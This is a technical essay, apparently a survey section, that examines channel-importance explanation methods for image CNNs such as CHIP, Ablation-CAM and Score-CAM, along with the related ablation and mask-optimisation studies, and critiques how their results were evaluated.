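VGG16 is built differently, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes. Its last convolutional layer outputs 512 channels, each a 14 by 14 grid. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which shrinks each grid to 7 by 7 and leaves 25,088 numbers in total. These go through two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each, both with ReLUs, then a third with 1,000 units, one per class, and finally a softmax. The first fully connected layer has about 103 million of the network's 138 million weights. It attaches separate weights to every position in every channel, so no single number in the network measures how much channel 212 counts towards "Pomeranian".

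One way to get a weight for each channel and class is to change the network and retrain it, as Zhou and colleagues did for CAM. For VGG, this raised the share of images whose top label was wrong from 31.2% to 33.4%. The weights can then be read directly, but they belong to the new network. CHIP keeps the original network and replaces the fully connected layers only in its surrogate. The surrogate has 512 weights per class and must approximate layers with more than 100 million weights.

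The approximation assumes that the channels' effects add up. COAR's results suggest that sums can predict the effects of ablations well, even in deep networks. But those results are for a single image, with a tenth or less of the filters switched off. CHIP's runs range from nearly all channels open to nearly all closed, and its target is a probability, bounded between 0 and 1. If the score is close to 1, closing one channel may hardly change it, but closing the same channel may change it a lot when half of the others are closed too.

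CHIP also assumes that a channel's weight for a class is the same in every image. Suppose we add a second photograph to the two-channel example, with pooled activations of 8 and 2 and the same four scores as before. The first channel is twice as active as in the first photograph, but the probability is no higher, as one would expect when the softmax output is already close to 1. The first channel's weight would be 0.096 if fitted to this photograph alone, half its earlier value. A joint fit to both photographs gives weights of 0.111 and 0.108. With both channels open, the surrogate then predicts 0.66 for the first photograph and 1.11 for the second, although the network's score is 0.9 for each and a probability cannot exceed 1. The two weights are also nearly equal, although the first channel mattered more than four times as much as the second in each photograph.

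CHIP also assumes that position does not matter, because pooling removes it before the regression begins. A channel with the value 1 at all 196 positions has the same pooled activation in the recorded *z* as a channel with the value 196 in one corner and 0 elsewhere. The fully connected layers can respond to these two channels very differently, because max pooling passes on forty-nine 1s from the first and a single 196 from the second. If the network relied on where a pattern occurs, such as sky at the top of the picture, CHIP's weights could not show it.

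### From weights to a heatmap

To explain a new photograph, nobody has to close any gates. The network runs once, with everything open, and CHIP adds up the channels of the chosen layer with the weights it has learned for the class:

$$\tilde{A}^c = \sum_k w_c^k A_k$$

The formula is the same as CAM's, with CHIP's weights in place of the classifier's. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) presents a method that computes new weights for each image, as Grad-CAM does. CHIP instead uses the same weights for every image of a class, so the maps for two such images differ only because their channel activations differ.

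Suppose the two channels of the earlier example have four positions each. The first channel is 16 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 4 in both bottom cells and 0 in the top cells, which gives the same pooled activations as before, 4 and 2. With the original weights of 0.192 and 0.083, the map is 3.07 at the top left, 0 at the top right and 0.33 in each bottom cell. The average of these four values is 0.933, which equals the score that the surrogate predicts with both channels open. The two are always equal, because averaging the map over its positions averages each channel into its pooled activation. A CHIP map therefore spreads the surrogate's prediction over the picture.

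The regression has no information about where in the picture a channel's contribution belongs. The map divides each channel's contribution among the positions in proportion to the activation there. This is correct in a network built for CAM, where the classifier treats all positions alike, but it is a guess in VGG16, whose fully connected layers treat positions differently. The guess may often be good, since an object is likely to be where the channels that respond to it are active, but the perturbations did not test it.

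The map for the last convolutional layer of VGG16 is also coarse, with 14 by 14 positions. The first layer has 64 channels at the full 224 by 224, so Cui and colleagues learn a second set of weights there, by closing first-layer gates and leaving all others open. They then enlarge the coarse map, multiply the two maps position by position, and call the result Refined CHIP. It combines the last layer's selection of the object with the first layer's detail. Suppose the last-layer map is 3 on a dog and 0.1 on a fence behind it, and the first-layer map is 0.8 on the edges of the fur, 0.1 on a smooth patch of the dog and 0.9 on the edges of the fence. The products are 2.4 for the edges of the fur, 0.3 for the smooth patch and 0.09 for the edges of the fence.

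The product no longer averages to a predicted score, so its values can only be ranked against others in the same picture. Unlike Grad-CAM, CHIP's formula does not set negative totals to zero, so a position that counts against the class in both layers would have a positive product and appear to count in favour of it.

The linear surrogate is also much harder to justify for the first layer. Twelve more convolutional layers lie between it and the fully connected layers, and each of its 64 pooled activations measures little more than how much of a certain edge or colour the whole picture contains. A zebra and a picket fence could have similar values for all 64. The class-specific information in a Refined CHIP image therefore probably comes from the last convolutional layer, while the fine lines show where the picture has edges.

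## What did the CHIP experiments show?

Cui and colleagues judged CHIP mostly by its heatmaps. In their main experiment, they measured how well the maps locate objects in photographs. Only this experiment has error rates for a whole dataset. In the others, they examined selected pictures and compared the channel weights of three classes.

### From a heatmap to a box

The main experiment is a test of weakly supervised localisation, which means locating objects with a network that has learned from image labels but never from boxes. The heatmaps used the weights that CHIP had learned from the training photographs for the last convolutional layer of VGG16. The test set was the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. For each photograph, the procedure was as follows:

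1. VGG16 predicts a class, and the explanation method draws a heatmap for it.
2. A threshold, set as a fraction of the map's maximum, removes the weaker positions.
3. A box goes around the largest connected region that remains.
4. The overlap between this box and the human one, divided by the area the two cover together, gives the intersection over union (IoU).

The ImageNet competition accepts a box if its IoU is at least 0.5. If a dog's true box is 100 by 100 pixels, a 60 by 60 box around its face has an IoU of 0.36, and a 150 by 150 box that contains the whole dog has an IoU of 0.44, so both fail.

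A photograph counts as an error if either the label or the box is wrong. For the top-5 error, VGG16 can predict five classes with a box for each, and the photograph counts as correct if at least one class and its box are both right.

| Method | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) | Wrong box when the top label is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIP | 51.45 | 40.16 | 30.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.47 | 46.35 | 37.7 |
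| Plain gradient | 61.11 | 51.43 | 44.3 |
| c-MWP | 70.92 | 63.01 | 58.4 |

The last column is calculated from the top-1 errors. VGG16's top label was wrong for 30.12% of the photographs regardless of which method drew the box, so only the rest of each error is due to the heatmap. c-MWP, in the bottom row, is a form of excitation backprop, a method by Zhang, Bargal and colleagues. It passes credit for a class backward through the network and subtracts the credit that would go to the opposite of that class.

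CHIP's lead over Grad-CAM is about 2,500 photographs, far too many to be due to chance. But no other group seems to have repeated the experiment or included CHIP in a later comparison, so the figures depend on one paper.

### Choosing the threshold

For each method, Cui and colleagues tried a grid of thresholds and kept the one that gave the best localisation. This treats the methods equally, but the search needs human-drawn boxes, which the task is supposed to do without. They mention no separate set of photographs for the search, so the errors are probably best cases. Grad-CAM gained almost nothing from the search, but how much CHIP gained is unknown. Grad-CAM's originally published errors on VGG16, with the threshold fixed at 15% of the maximum, were 56.51% and 46.41%.

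A heatmap that ignores the picture shows what a threshold search can do. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) uses one as a baseline, a round blob in the middle of every image. In the version in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022), the image is 224 pixels wide and the blob's value at a distance *r* from the centre is

$$C(r) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad \sigma = 56$$

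When the baseline map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives a centred box about 130 pixels wide, and a threshold of 0.15 gives one about 212 pixels wide. Searching for the best threshold therefore amounts to finding the box size that suits the dataset's objects. Cui and colleagues don't include this baseline, so it is hard to say how much of CHIP's success comes from objects being large and central.

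The problem is common to the field. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argue that the task is ill-posed if a method has only image labels. They tuned every method on a small set of photographs with boxes, separate from the test set. The five most recent methods then brought no major improvement over CAM, and existing methods did worse than a model trained directly on the tuning boxes. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) reports that selecting models by image labels alone leads to poor localisation. Tuning on approximate boxes generated for the validation set worked about as well as tuning on the test boxes, and it reduced the number of thresholds to try on the test set from 1,000 to one.

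Cui and colleagues may also have chosen CHIP's kernel width σ and penalty λ to get good localisation. They don't report the values they used. Choosing them this way would have given CHIP an advantage over Grad-CAM, which has no comparable settings.

### Good boxes and faithful maps

Even a fair win at localisation would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because boxes around objects, as in the pointing game, don't show what the network relied on. In one of Cui and colleagues' example pictures, a fish hides near coral. They count it in CHIP's favour that it highlighted the fish while LIME and Grad-CAM highlighted the background. But coral is a reasonable clue that a picture contains a fish, and if VGG16 used that clue, the LIME and Grad-CAM maps were more faithful. Covering the coral and recording the class probability would have helped to show whether it did, but they report no such test.

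A map can also score poorly against the boxes because it is too specific. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) uses pairs of bird classes and treats the body parts that differ between them as the true location of the evidence. A map that marks only one of these parts could be exactly right, but the box around it would be far too small to match a box around the whole bird.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) presents a test in which the right answer does not depend on what people find relevant. It arranges several pictures in a grid and gives each its own classification head, which the other pictures cannot influence, so any credit a method assigns to those other pictures is certainly a mistake. Localisation has still been used as evidence of faithfulness, for example in *HINT Hierarchical Neuron Concept Explainer* (2022),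 which links neurons to concepts.

CHIP's boxes test its channel weights even more indirectly. The channels in VGG16's last convolutional layer tend to respond to objects, so a plain sum of all 512 might locate many objects without learned channel weights. Cui and colleagues don't report how well such a sum does. They also don't switch off the highest-ranked channels to see how fast the class score falls, or repeat the fit on a network with randomised weights. They didn't check the surrogate's accuracy either, though they could easily have done so by keeping some of their runs out of the fit.

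### The selected pictures

A photograph of a lemon and a banana provides a more direct test of the weights. The channel values are the same for both classes, so any difference between CHIP's maps for "lemon" and "banana" must come from the weights. Grad-CAM's map for "lemon" also covered part of the banana, while CHIP's map, after multiplication by a guided-backpropagation image, showed only the lemon. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one photograph, and Cui and colleagues don't report how often CHIP separates two classes this well.

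In pictures with several fish or aeroplanes, CHIP marked all of them, while LIME and Grad-CAM missed some. The comparison is slightly unfair to LIME, because Cui and colleagues displayed only its five most important superpixels.

The CHIP experiments also included separate weights learned at each of VGG16's five pooling layers, which range from 64 channels of 112 by 112 positions to 512 channels of 7 by 7. For photographs of a cat, a dog and a bird, the shallowest maps showed edges and textures, and the deeper ones separated the animal more clearly from its background. Cui, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Multi-scale Interpretation Model for Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a similar division between fine features in shallow layers and attention in deep ones, using a method that combines perturbations with gradients. In the 2020 thesis *Interpretability of deep convolutional neural networks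 in image analysis*, Cui concludes from this division that CNNs make decisions in a way similar to humans. The maps only weakly support that conclusion, because almost any weighted sum of shallow channels would show edges, so the difference in appearance mostly reflects how VGG16's layers are built.

For scenes, Cui and colleagues used Inception-V3, a 48-layer CNN trained on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. They took test pictures from ADE20K, in which people have outlined the objects pixel by pixel, and compared each thresholded heatmap with the outline of the object they regarded as critical to the scene. They give IoU values for example pictures but no average over the dataset. For a picture of a valley, LIME and Grad-CAM got low IoUs because they marked the mountains, though a network could easily recognise a valley by the mountains around it. CHIP marked the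 valley and got a higher IoU. Cui and colleagues call this comparison a subjective assessment of whether the explanation matches human knowledge.

Unlike VGG16, Inception-V3 has only a linear layer after its pooled channels, as the networks built for CAM do, so its own channel weights can be read directly. If Cui and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to those channels, Grad-CAM's map used these weights, and the mountains did contribute strongly to the "valley" logit. CHIP's map could still be right about the probability, because mountains do little to make "valley" more probable if they raise the logit of a rival class such as "mountain" just as much. The paper does not compare CHIP's weights with the network's own, which would have shown how far the two explanations diverge.

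### Two frogs and a zebra

Cui and colleagues then compared the channel weights for bullfrog, tree frog and zebra in VGG16's last convolutional layer. Only a small subset of the 512 channels mattered for each class, partly because of the L1 penalty. They counted the channels the classes shared, first among each class's ten highest-weighted channels, and then among all channels whose weight exceeded a thousandth of that class's largest weight. The two frogs shared more channels with each other than with the zebra.

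Two random sets of ten channels out of 512 would share 100/512, or about 0.2, channels on average, so even two or three shared channels would be well above chance. Some of the overlap may come from how CHIP fits the weights, however. Each picture counts in proportion to the class probability, so a picture to which VGG16 gives 0.5 for bullfrog and 0.4 for tree frog strongly influences both regressions. Hardly any picture will strongly influence both the bullfrog and the zebra regression.

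A channel with the same high weight for both frogs helps explain why the network predicted "bullfrog" rather than "zebra", but only channels whose weights differ between the frogs can help explain why it did not predict "tree frog". *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks* also allows classes to share channels. It divides a trained network into one sub-network per class, and a unit can belong to several sub-networks.

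Three hand-picked classes out of 1,000 can't establish a general pattern. In *Feature-flow Interpretation of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cui, Wang and Wang add some evidence from photographs of cocks and sorrels (reddish-brown horses). They selected important channels for each photograph at several depths, then measured the overlap between two photographs as the number of channels selected for both divided by the number selected for either. In VGG16's last pooling layer, the overlap was larger within a class than between the two classes. In the first pooling layer, the two overlaps differed little, as expected if its channels respond to general features such as colour. But the method takes its last-layer importance values from CHIP, so some of the agreement within a class may result from the method itself.

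### One set of weights for every picture

Cui and colleagues argue that class-wide weights are steadier and more representative than weights taken from one image, because the peculiarities of a single image may affect Grad-CAM's weights. They also think that drawing on a large dataset improves localisation.

This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect, because CHIP also differs from Grad-CAM in using perturbations instead of gradients, penalising large weights and keeping negative values in the map. Averaging Grad-CAM's weights over a class and drawing boxes with the averages could test the argument. Fitting CHIP to two halves of the training set and comparing the results could test steadiness directly. Cui and colleagues report neither test. Pooling also cannot remove a bias that most of the photographs share, such as fish nearly always appearing beside coral.

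A class-wide weight can also be wrong for individual pictures, as an example from the feature-flow paper shows. In three photographs of cocks, channel 219 of VGG16's last pooling layer responded to the neck in side view. A fourth photograph showed no neck from the side, and the channel's activity there was unrelated to necks. The feature-flow method selects channels for each photograph, and it left channel 219 out of the fourth explanation. CHIP would give the channel the same weight in all four. If the channel were inactive in the fourth photograph, it would add nothing to the map, because its weight would be multiplied by zero. But if the channel responded to something else, CHIP's map would show that as evidence for "cock".

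Atypical photographs also tend to have less influence on the fit, because the network is often less confident about them. But people are especially likely to want an explanation when the network's confidence is low or its prediction is wrong.

In a later paper, *Interpreting Bottom-up Decision-Making of CNNs via Hierarchical Inference*, Wang, Cui and colleagues from the same group returned to fitting one photograph at a time. Their method closes channels at random and uses the same kernel and penalty as CHIP, then translates the resulting weights into named concepts. They studied how ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, recognised houses, using 20 photographs of houses with a curb, 20 with a hedge and 20 with a swimming pool. Strengthening the pattern of channels for "swimming pool" raised the house score by 0.175 in the pool photographs and by 0.014 in the hedge photographs, and lowered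 it by 0.012 in the curb photographs. The average change over all three groups was an increase of 0.059, well below the result for the pool photographs and above the results for the other two groups.

The channels' weights don't vary with the surroundings because, as Wang and colleagues note, the mapping from these channels to the house score is linear. An identical change to the channels would change the score by the same amount in every photograph, so the changes to the channels must have differed in size. In this network, unlike in VGG16, one weight per channel and class is exact for the logit in every photograph.

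Channel importance for a class can be estimated from individual images, without a class-wide fit. Fong and colleagues estimated a separate channel mask for every ImageNet validation image and then averaged the masks within each class. The individual masks can still be used to find images for which the class average is misleading.

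## What does removing one channel at a time reveal?

CHIP closes many channels at once, so it needs a regression to work out how much each one contributed. A simpler method is to close one channel at a time by setting all its values to zero, run a set of photographs through the network, and record how much each class loses.

### Small losses overall, large losses for single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed one channel at a time from AlexNet and ResNet18. They trained both networks on ImageNet and on 1.6 million scene photographs from Places. For each channel, they recorded the drop in accuracy on validation photographs, overall and for each class.

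One channel in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although removing any single channel lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

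The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is the average over the classes. A loss of 50 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.14 points, and small gains in other classes can offset part of that. Closing a channel can also lower the probability of the correct class without changing accuracy. If the probability of "waterfall" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the predicted label is still right.

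The largest accuracy drop among hundreds of classes will be large partly by chance. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so a single changed prediction can move a class's accuracy by two percentage points. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's channels into the same number of random mixtures, removed one mixture, and rotated the rest back. Removing a mixture did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a channel, so chance alone does not explain the class-specific losses.

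They then removed several channels in a row from the AlexNet trained on Places. At each step, they removed whichever remaining channel's removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five channels lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random channels made almost no difference. Since the average class started at about 51%, ten of the layer's 256 channels accounted for most of its accuracy. The drops might be somewhat smaller on new photographs, because the paper doesn't mention using a separate set of images to choose the channels. Still, this is better evidence than CHIP's short lists that a class can depend on few channels, because no penalty forced these lists to be short.

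Training also affects how much a class depends on a few channels. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet while switching off a random half of the last layer's channels at each step, a technique called dropout. Removing one channel from this network did much less damage to any single class, though the network was 2% less accurate to begin with.

### The dispute over class-selective channels

Zhou and colleagues were responding to Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, who had questioned whether channels that respond mainly to one class matter much at all. They measured a channel's class selectivity as

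$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the channel's mean pooled activation for the class that activates it most, and μ<sub>−max</sub> is its mean for all other classes. A channel with means of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of 0.5. A channel that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues removed channels one at a time and recorded how much the loss on the whole test set rose, loss being the error measure that training minimises. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, removing selective channels did less damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, though nearly all of it came from the early layers. The researchers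 suggested that highly selective channels may even harm a network and that studying them may be misleading, but said these points needed further work.

Removing a channel can badly damage one class while barely changing overall accuracy. Suppose that removing one channel lowers accuracy by 60 points on just one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while removing another lowers it by half a point on every class. Overall accuracy falls by 0.06 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the second channel looks about eight times as important. Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in the same AlexNet. The more selective a channel was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt the worst-hit class. A simple classifier trained on the selectivity values of channels from three networks correctly predicted the worst-hit class, out of 365, for 38% of the channels in two other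 networks.

So the dispute was largely about averaging. But averaging explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, because with ten classes a 60-point loss in one class would lower overall accuracy by 6 points. Zhou and colleagues did not test a network with so few classes. The suggestion that selective channels are harmful has weaker support. Showing harm would require evidence that networks improve without these channels, but Morcos and colleagues mostly found that removing them did little damage. Their other evidence was that batch normalisation, a training technique that tends to improve networks, made channels less selective.

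In a very small network, removing a single unit can greatly reduce overall accuracy. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units to recognise handwritten digits. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points. Removing another lowered it by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. That second unit may have been lowering the score for 5, but because the network picks the digit with the highest score, accuracy on 5 can also rise when the other digits' scores fall more than the score for 5.

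These measurements describe the network as trained, and the damage may not be permanent. Meyes and colleagues also removed up to 80% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG16, and brief retraining restored most of the lost accuracy.

### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, used the same kind of removal to explain a single photograph. Their method closes each channel of a layer in turn and gives it the weight

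$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(-k)}}{S_c}$$

*S<sub>c</sub>* is the class score for the photograph, and *S<sub>c</sub>*<sup>(−*k*)</sup> is the score with channel *k* set to zero. In the two-channel example used for CHIP, the score is 0.9 with both channels open, 0.2 without the first and 0.8 without the second. Each channel's weight is the drop in score divided by *S<sub>c</sub>*, which gives 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. The division turns the drops into shares of the original score and keeps the channels in the same order if that score is positive. A logit can be zero or negative, in which case the formula fails. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, as in Grad-CAM.

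Ablation avoids the saturation that affects gradients because it removes a channel's whole activation instead of changing it slightly. A channel can still get too low a weight if similar channels stay active and compensate for its removal.

Ablation-CAM's weights also measure something different from Grad-CAM's. In a network built for CAM, with its bias at zero, Grad-CAM recovers the classifier weight *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* up to a constant factor, while removing the channel measures its contribution to the logit, *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>F<sub>k</sub>*. The contribution is often what one wants to know. To draw the heatmap, however, Ablation-CAM multiplies the contribution by the channel's activations, so the activations count twice. If a network has only two channels, with equal classifier weights and pooled activations of 4 and 1, CAM weights them equally, while Ablation-CAM gives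 them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Its heatmap favours the more active channel and no longer adds up to the logit, so the list of weights is more informative than the heatmap for a reader interested in channels.

### Score-CAM perturbs pixels

*Score-CAM* (2020) presents a method that also gives each channel a weight from a forward pass, but it never closes a channel. For each channel, it works as follows:

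1. Enlarge the channel to the size of the picture and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the picture by the result, which darkens every region where the channel was inactive.
3. Run the network on the masked picture and record the class score.
4. Subtract the score of a baseline picture. The difference is the channel's weight.

Score-CAM is thus closer to RISE than to Ablation-CAM, but unlike RISE, it takes the shapes of its masks from the channels. When the network processes the masked picture, all of its channels can change, including the one that supplied the mask.

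Suppose again that a fur channel and an ear channel have identical activations, but the network uses only the fur channel for "Pomeranian". Score-CAM gives both channels the same weight because their masks are identical. Ablation-CAM would give the ear channel a weight of zero, because removing it doesn't change the class score. A high Score-CAM weight means that the region where a channel is active contains enough evidence for the class, regardless of what the channel itself contributes. Because Score-CAM rescales the masks, a channel that responds only faintly over the dog can also produce as strong a mask as a very active one.

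Both methods have difficulty with classes that receive low scores. In *FD-CAM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) show a photograph that VGG16 gives a 97.12% probability of "dog" and 0.68% of "cat". Perturbing a channel may barely change the probability of "cat", so the weights may not distinguish the channels that matter to that class from the others. FD-CAM turns each channel off or on together with the channels most similar to it, then combines the result with Grad-CAM's weights.

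### The cost of one run per channel

Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM need a forward pass for every channel, which means 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and 2,048 for that of ResNet50. Ablation-CAM's passes can take less computation because, as with CHIP, the earlier layers need to run only once per picture. The *ablation cam* file in the pytorch-grad-cam library stores the chosen layer's activations for this purpose. Score-CAM changes the picture, so the whole network has to run each time.

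*Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods using 256 channels. The last column gives the share of the class score that the network loses when the picture is multiplied by the heatmap, so lower is better.

| Method | Forward passes | Seconds per image | Confidence drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.078 | 17.94 |
| Ablation-CAM | 256 | 2.206 | 12.38 |
| Score-CAM | 256 | 4.647 | 12.21 |
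| Cluster-CAM | 6 | 0.382 | 11.60 |

Score-CAM and Cluster-CAM have an advantage on the confidence drop because they choose their weights the same way it is measured, by multiplying the picture by a mask. Ablation-CAM did almost as well without that advantage.

Cluster-CAM saves time by sorting similar channels into a few clusters, averaging each cluster, and using the averages as masks. It makes its heatmap by subtracting the lowest-scoring cluster from the highest-scoring one, so it doesn't measure the importance of individual channels. Feng and colleagues also found that the heatmaps change with the number of clusters. *Ablation-CAM++* (Salama, Adly and Torki, 2022) groups channels too, but it removes each group the way Ablation-CAM removes a single channel. Grouping is faster, but Eshghi and colleagues note that it can smooth away fine detail.

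ReciproCAM perturbs positions in the feature maps instead of channels. ResNet50's last layer has 2,048 channels but only 49 positions, so there is much less to test. According to Eshghi and colleagues, ReciproCAM ran 148 times faster than Score-CAM. It suits someone who wants only a heatmap, but it can't show which channel mattered. Another method in their review, gScoreCAM, still tests channels but uses gradients to select the few worth a forward pass. This made Score-CAM about eight times faster on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text.

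Running the network once per channel is still slow on recent hardware and software. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) measured 916 milliseconds per image for Grad-CAM and 7,496 for Score-CAM on the EfficientNet-B1 network. Score-CAM took about 8 times as long as Grad-CAM, compared with about 60 times in Feng and colleagues' measurements, so the slowdown depends heavily on the network and the implementation. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues considered one pass per channel prohibitive for wide layers and left Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM out of their main comparison.

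It is less clear whether the extra time produces a better explanation. Li and colleagues tested heatmaps for VGG16 by deleting pixels from 2,000 pictures in order of importance, and by inserting them in the same order, while recording the class probability. On their combined score, where higher is better, Grad-CAM reached 0.424, Score-CAM 0.436 and Ablation-CAM 0.449. XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that needs only one backward pass, reached 0.439, just above Score-CAM. Such rankings do not reliably hold for other networks. In the 2026 tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, XGrad-CAM's insertion score on photographs of everyday objects was 0.674, far below Grad-CAM's 0.837.

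Other comparisons from 2026 are also mixed. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) tested heatmaps for ConvNeXt-Base, a more modern CNN, on photographs of birds and pets. Score-CAM's maps overlapped best with the outlines of the animals, but the paper's new method did better at insertion and deletion. *DD-CAM* (2026), which looks for a minimal set of channels that preserves the network's decision, reports a slightly higher score for Score-CAM on a measure that combines faithfulness with simplicity, but Score-CAM highlighted much larger regions and needed 2.4 times as much computation. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) combines Grad-CAM and Score-CAM into a single heatmap. Eshghi and colleagues still recommend Grad-CAM-type methods for a quick first look.

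### One image or a whole class

Ablation can explain a classifier's output for one image or for many. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) calls these local and global explanations. The drop for a single photograph gives a local explanation, and averaging the drops over all photographs of a class gives a global one.

For VGG16, closing each of the 512 channels in turn for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs would take 25.6 million runs. Each run returns scores for all 1,000 classes, so the runs would produce a table like CHIP's, with a value for every pair of channel and class. CHIP uses about five times as many runs, but it also tests channels when many others are closed. In the two-channel example, opening the second channel adds 0.1 to the score if the first is open and 0.2 if it is closed. Removing one channel at a time measures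 only the 0.1, while CHIP's regression uses both values and gives a contribution of 0.167.

The average drop suits questions about a class as a whole, such as whether "youth hostel" depends on beds, or which classes the network would recognize less well if someone deleted a channel to shrink it. But the average can hide opposite effects. If closing a channel lowers the class probability by 0.2 in half of the photographs and raises it by 0.2 in the other half, the average drop is zero, even though the channel changes the probability in every photograph.

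CHIP's class weights are convenient for making heatmaps of large numbers of photographs, since each new map takes one run of the network. Ablation-CAM takes 512 runs per photograph, so after about 250,000 photographs it would have used as much computation as CHIP does initially. But Ablation-CAM measures how much each channel mattered to a particular photograph, which is necessary for investigating a particular mistake. If the network labels a youth hostel as a hospital room, the bed channel's average importance for either class doesn't show whether the bed caused the error. One can test this directly by closing the channel for that photograph and recording the scores of both classes.

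## Can the important channels be found by optimisation?

CHIP closes channels at random, and Ablation-CAM closes them one at a time. Neither searches for the combination of channels behind a decision. A layer with 512 channels has 2<sup>512</sup> combinations, too many to try, but optimisation can search without trying them all. If a gate can take any value between 0 and 1, the class score has a gradient with respect to that gate, so gradient descent can adjust all the gates together towards a chosen goal. The choice of goal matters because the channels that are enough for a decision may not be the ones it depends on.

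### Sufficient and necessary channels

A set of channels is sufficient for a decision if the network still makes that decision with every other channel closed, and necessary if closing only that set changes the decision.

Suppose a network labels a picture "Pomeranian" exactly when an ear channel and at least one of two fur channels are open. The ear channel is necessary but not sufficient. Neither fur channel is necessary, because the other can replace it. A search for the smallest sufficient set will return the ear channel and one fur channel, chosen arbitrarily. A search for the smallest set whose removal destroys the decision will return the ear channel alone.

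Real CNNs seem to have such backups. In *ConceptFlow* (2025), lightly pruning the pathways that carry recognisable concepts reduced accuracy only slightly, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways with similar content. Removing one channel at a time, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues did, tests only whether each channel is necessary, so it misses channels that have a backup.

### The smallest set that keeps the score

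Fong and colleagues search for sufficient channels by adapting their fixed-area pixel masks. They work on a layer of GoogLeNet called inception4d, which has 528 channels of 14 by 14 positions. For one picture, they look for a mask *m*, with a value between 0 and 1 for each channel, that gives the highest logit while keeping a chosen number *a* of channels:

$$m_a = \arg\max_m\; S_c(m\odot A) - \lambda R_a(m), \qquad R_a(m) = \lVert \mathrm{sort}(m) - r_a\rVert^2$$

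*A* is the stack of 528 channels, *m* ⊙ *A* is the same stack with each channel multiplied by its mask value, and *S<sub>c</sub>* is the logit that the later layers compute from it. The penalty *R<sub>a</sub>* sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with *r<sub>a</sub>*, a list of 528 − *a* zeros followed by *a* ones.

With five channels and *a* = 2, the mask (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.3) becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9) after sorting. The target is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), so the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.31. Its gradient pushes the two highest values towards 1 and the other three towards 0. A penalty on the sum of the mask values would not do this, because a mask with all five values at 0.4 has the same sum as the target without singling out any channels. The sorted penalty for that mask is 1.2.

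The search takes 300 steps. λ rises from 0 to 1,500 during the first half, so the logit can shape the mask before the penalty is strong enough to force a selection of channels. Here *a* sets the number of channels kept, and λ only has to be large enough to enforce it, whereas in CHIP λ itself controls that number. The pixel version also requires smooth masks. Smoothness makes no sense for channels, because channel 211 is no closer to channel 212 than to any other.

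Fong and colleagues repeat the search for 21 values of *a* between 1 and 528 and take the smallest set that at least matches the logit of the untouched network:

$$a^* = \min\{a : S_c(m_a\odot A) \ge S_c(A)\}$$

In one example, 25 channels, less than 5% of the layer, were enough. The next smaller size tested was 20, so the true minimum may be a little lower. It may also be lower because gradient descent does not always find the best set of a given size.

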